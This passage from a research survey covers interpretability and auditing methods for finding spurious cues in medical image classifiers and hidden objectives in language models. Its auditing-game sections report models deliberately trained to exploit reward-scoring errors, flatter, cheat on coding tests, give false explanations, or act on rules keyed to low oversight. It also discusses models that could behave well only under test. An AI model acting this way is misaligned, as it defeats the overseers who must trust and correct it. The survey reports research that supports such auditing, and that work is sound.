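That doesn't show that an ordinary network uses this information. To test this, the team took networks trained on full X-rays and hid parts of the image only during testing. For all five conditions in the study, these networks performed better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because an image that shows only the lungs is mostly black, and a network may perform poorly on such images simply because it wasn't trained on them.

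Choosing what to hide still requires domain expertise. Masking only the lungs leaves an enlarged heart visible, and fluid can collect just outside the lungs' outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read some of the images. The images with the lungs masked contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found only 2, one of which was an enlarged heart, so the networks were probably using something that a doctor would not.

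On 22,004 X-rays from a US collection, networks trained with the rectangle over the lungs scored only 0.52–0.58, so what they had learned did not transfer. Networks trained on the exact outline of the lungs did little better (0.53–0.60), so poor results on new data don't prove that a network relied on a spurious cue.

A model can also pass a masking test by using a wrong cue inside the right area. The team repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, using networks that detect glaucoma. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden. But doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre and don't treat the disc's size alone as a sign of disease. When the team slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only networks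 rose to 1.0. These networks may have been using the size of the visible area, although the larger opening also showed some tissue around the disc.

Some cues do not occupy a distinct area of an image that could be covered up. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work on classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The researchers compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for the patient's sex and race. From the overlap, they concluded that the classifiers used cues to both sex and race, although people could not see these cues in the scans.

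### Changing one thing at a time

The two images in a controlled pair differ in exactly one property. If a feature tracks that property, its activity should change between the images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces two sets of such pairs, made with an image generator. In synCUB, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In synCOCO, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene.

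The researchers first used photographs that people had already annotated to find the features that best match each attribute, usually allowing up to three features per attribute. For each pair, they then recorded a response of 1 if the matched features went from inactive to active, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. The score is

(average response for the added attribute) − (average response for the removed attribute)

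A perfect set of features would score 2 on the birds and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added. An SAE with random weights scored close to zero, as it should, but some established interpretability measures barely distinguished it from a trained SAE.

Tests with the pairs found errors that comparison with the annotations had missed. For one common type of SAE, increasing the number of features improved the match with the bird annotations but eventually made the features respond much less reliably to the edits. A feature can match an attribute in photographs because it responds to something that usually occurs with that attribute, and still fail to respond when only the attribute changes.

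Like the scores for written descriptions, this tests description and not relevance, so a chest-drain feature could pass.

Pairs are also hard to make in medicine. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a chosen condition to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images without knowing which condition each was meant to show. They judged 93% realistic, and for six of the eight conditions the requested finding was present in 89–99% of cases. But an enlarged heart often appeared without being requested. It was present in 92% of images edited to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible because heart failure can cause both. It also appeared in 35–50% of the images edited to show each of the other conditions.

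Cooke and colleagues then tested four existing models on the edited X-rays. Adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others, and they interpreted this as evidence of shortcuts. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a model that reports an enlarged heart is right if the editing tool has also added one. In that case, a lay overseer who assumed the tool had made only the requested edit would have wrongly blamed the model.

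### Keeping only what is stable

If a component of a network matters only because of a few odd images, it should lose its importance when those images change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this idea into a guarantee. A circuit is the part of a network that handles one task, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers usually find it from a set of example images, and replacing a few of the images can produce a different circuit. The new method works as follows:

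1. Delete each image with probability p, and find the circuit using those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component if it is reliably in more than a share τ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than τ.
4. Abstain on the remaining components, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, a decision to keep or exclude a component will then be the same for any set of images that differs from the original by at most r additions, removals or replacements, where

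r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Most of the image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. This gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. To cover five changes with the same τ, the method would have to delete about 89% of the images each time.

The measured results go beyond what the guarantee covers. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy using 34% of the network's components, while standard circuits reached 83% using 70%. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy and the standard circuits 60%, although the full network reached only 7%.

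These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%, and removing components that support other answers makes this more likely. The components that the method dropped are more encouraging. For "digital watch", those it abstained on were mostly active on things like hands and wrists, and the method dropped them without anyone having to recognise what they responded to.

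A stable component can still detect the wrong thing, such as a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain. A random 40 of them will include about 32 that show a drain, and always at least 20. A component that detects drains would probably survive every deletion, because doctors consistently treat the condition with drains.

New data may not help either, because doctors at other hospitals also use drains. To expose the cue, an auditor needs images that show the disease without a drain or a drain without the disease, and reliable labels to find them. For *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues inspected some X-rays that a network had labeled as drain-free and found a drain in three of them. Stability can show that a feature is not an accident of the sample, but someone who knows how the data arose still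 has to explain why the feature is stable.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a flaw and measure whether investigators find it. Because the researchers put the flaw there, they know the right answer without needing domain expertise. In the best-known game, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), a language model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this objective.

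The teams could examine SAE features but also had other techniques, so their success doesn't show how much the features contributed. The game is also hard to automate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator with interpretability tools, a chat interface and data analysis tools solved the game only 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more systematically, using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model. The best additional tool, which had the model continue a varied set of texts, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

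SAE features did help in some cases. With one model that argued against regulating AI, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the features and 8 with them, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs. Another model cheated on programming tests, and the investigator had a good description of its features, which related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator did not recognise that the description was relevant and kept asking general questions about coding.

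In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues isolated what internal tools add when a model's own explanation can't be trusted. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. A rule might depend on whether oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation.

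An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, plus at most one other kind of evidence, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the investigator's accuracy in percent. The last row gives the accuracy of a simple program that searches for rules consistent with the ten decisions.

| Further evidence | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
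| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Program, no AI | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

A truthful explanation was the most useful evidence. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the answer. Its advantage was real but small. When the explanation was false, a simple program did almost as well without looking inside the model, though it had the unfair advantage of knowing what form the rule took.

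SAE features didn't help, even though the tool selected them by their estimated effect on the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that the SAE scores were no better than chance at distinguishing facts in the rule from irrelevant ones. The features reflected the question's topic more than what decided the answer. The SAEs came from a public set made for the original model, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. SAEs trained on the audited model might do better.

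### Why success may not transfer

The way researchers plant a flaw can make it unusually easy or hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that most models showed a given quirk about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Mixing the quirk into an earlier stage of training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end, often made it harder to find. So did training a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk.

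Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising answers to real users' requests and edited the requests to find the cause. One model wrongly described the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The test requires only counting errors before and after the edit, although recognising the error takes some knowledge of programming.

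They then tested whether tools that examine a model's internals could help an AI predict the effects of such edits. SAEs and two tools that describe a model's activity in words did not improve its predictions, though earlier studies had found all three useful on planted quirks. A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas a natural cause is usually already in the request. The tools typically picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

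### Testing the labelers

The overseer could also use planted cues to measure a labeler's sensitivity before the real audit. This would involve training a copy of the classifier on data with a planted cue, finding the features that respond to it, and mixing them with ordinary ones. To measure how often labelers wrongly flag legitimate features, the overseer would also need to include features that specialists have already approved.

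*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows one way to create the cues. The researchers altered chest X-rays and skin images by adding either noise, like that from a particular scanner, or small squares that stood in for hospital tags and devices. The cues went with one diagnosis in the training data but were balanced across diagnoses in the test data. The researchers used these cues to test a training method, not labelers.

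If a labeler catches all 30 of 30 planted features, the overseer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of features of that kind. But the result may not hold for other kinds. If wₖ is the share of the real spurious features that are of kind k, and sₖ is the labeler's sensitivity to that kind, their overall sensitivity is

s = Σₖ wₖ·sₖ

A lay labeler might catch 95% of squares and tags but only 40% of cues like chest drains, which require medical knowledge to recognise. If the real audit contains equal numbers of each, the labeler's overall sensitivity is 67.5%, and a test that used only squares would overestimate it. The overseer doesn't know the real proportions, so it is safer to report sensitivity separately for each kind of cue. A doctor also has to help design the harder cues, because an overseer who doesn't know what traces treatment leaves on an X-ray can't plant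 realistic ones.

### Does behaviour have to back up the evidence?

Some researchers doubt that internal evidence can persuade anyone unless the model's behaviour supports it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a case in which a tool reads a model's internal activity and reports that a planned action would be disastrous, but people can't see why, even after someone explains it. The essay argues that companies and governments would be unlikely to take costly action on such a report, even if there were strong evidence that the tool worked.

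The essay still describes uses for internal evidence. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or support one interpretation of observed behaviour. People who believe the evidence can also take precautions that require little effort. But the first use may currently add little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to suggest why a model behaved oddly. In each, they found that the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

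Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a model that always follows the rules from one that follows them only during tests. More tests of the same kind don't help, because both models pass them all. Distinguishing them would require other information, such as evidence from inside the model.

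The two arguments are compatible because Redwood Research is concerned with what will convince people, while Santos-Grueiro is concerned with what the evidence can establish. Even if internal evidence is needed, today's tools may not be able to supply it, and the results from AuditBench and Pando are discouraging.

The dispute usually matters less for an ordinary medical classifier. Such a classifier isn't built to recognise tests, and an auditor can often find or create images that show the suspected cue without the disease, or the disease without the cue. Where possible, the overseer should demand a test on such images before accepting a verdict. Where no such test is possible, as in the hard version of Marks's problem, unexplained internal evidence may justify delaying the model's use, but not a confident claim about what is wrong with it.

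### A protocol for the overseer

Parts of the following protocol have support from experiments, but no one seems to have tested the whole of it on feature labeling.

1. Label blind. Labelers see the activating examples and the model's purpose, and record a description and a relevance judgement before they see an AI's label or anyone else's. This is partly tested. Judging first brought no clear gain in accuracy in the diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, but it keeps the verdicts independent.

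2. Test the labelers on known cases. The overseer mixes in planted cues and approved features, and calculates each labeler's error rates for each kind. This is only proposed. Researchers have used planted cues to test tools and AI investigators, but apparently not to score human labelers feature by feature.

3. Allow "unknown" as an answer. The labeler says what information is missing, such as when doctors insert a tube. This is only proposed for labelers. Anani and colleagues tested abstention for components of a network, where an algorithm abstained because its results varied, not because it lacked knowledge.

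4. Send uncertain features with a large effect to an expert. If p is the probability that a feature is legitimate, the overseer can rank features by min(p, 1 − p) × (size of the feature's effect on the output). A feature with p = 0.5 and an effect of 0.2 scores 0.10, so it comes before one with p = 0.9 and an effect of 0.6, which scores 0.06. This is only proposed, and it works badly if labelers are confidently wrong. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the features that labelers felt sure about.

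5. Confirm by intervention. The overseer ablates the feature or edits the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they shifted the colour of skin images, and compares the result with the same change to a random feature or an unrelated part of the image. Researchers have tested this step in many settings, and it is good evidence of what the model uses. To check the relevance judgement as well, the overseer needs results on the cases that matter for the model's purpose, such as patients with a collapsed lung whom no one has treated yet.
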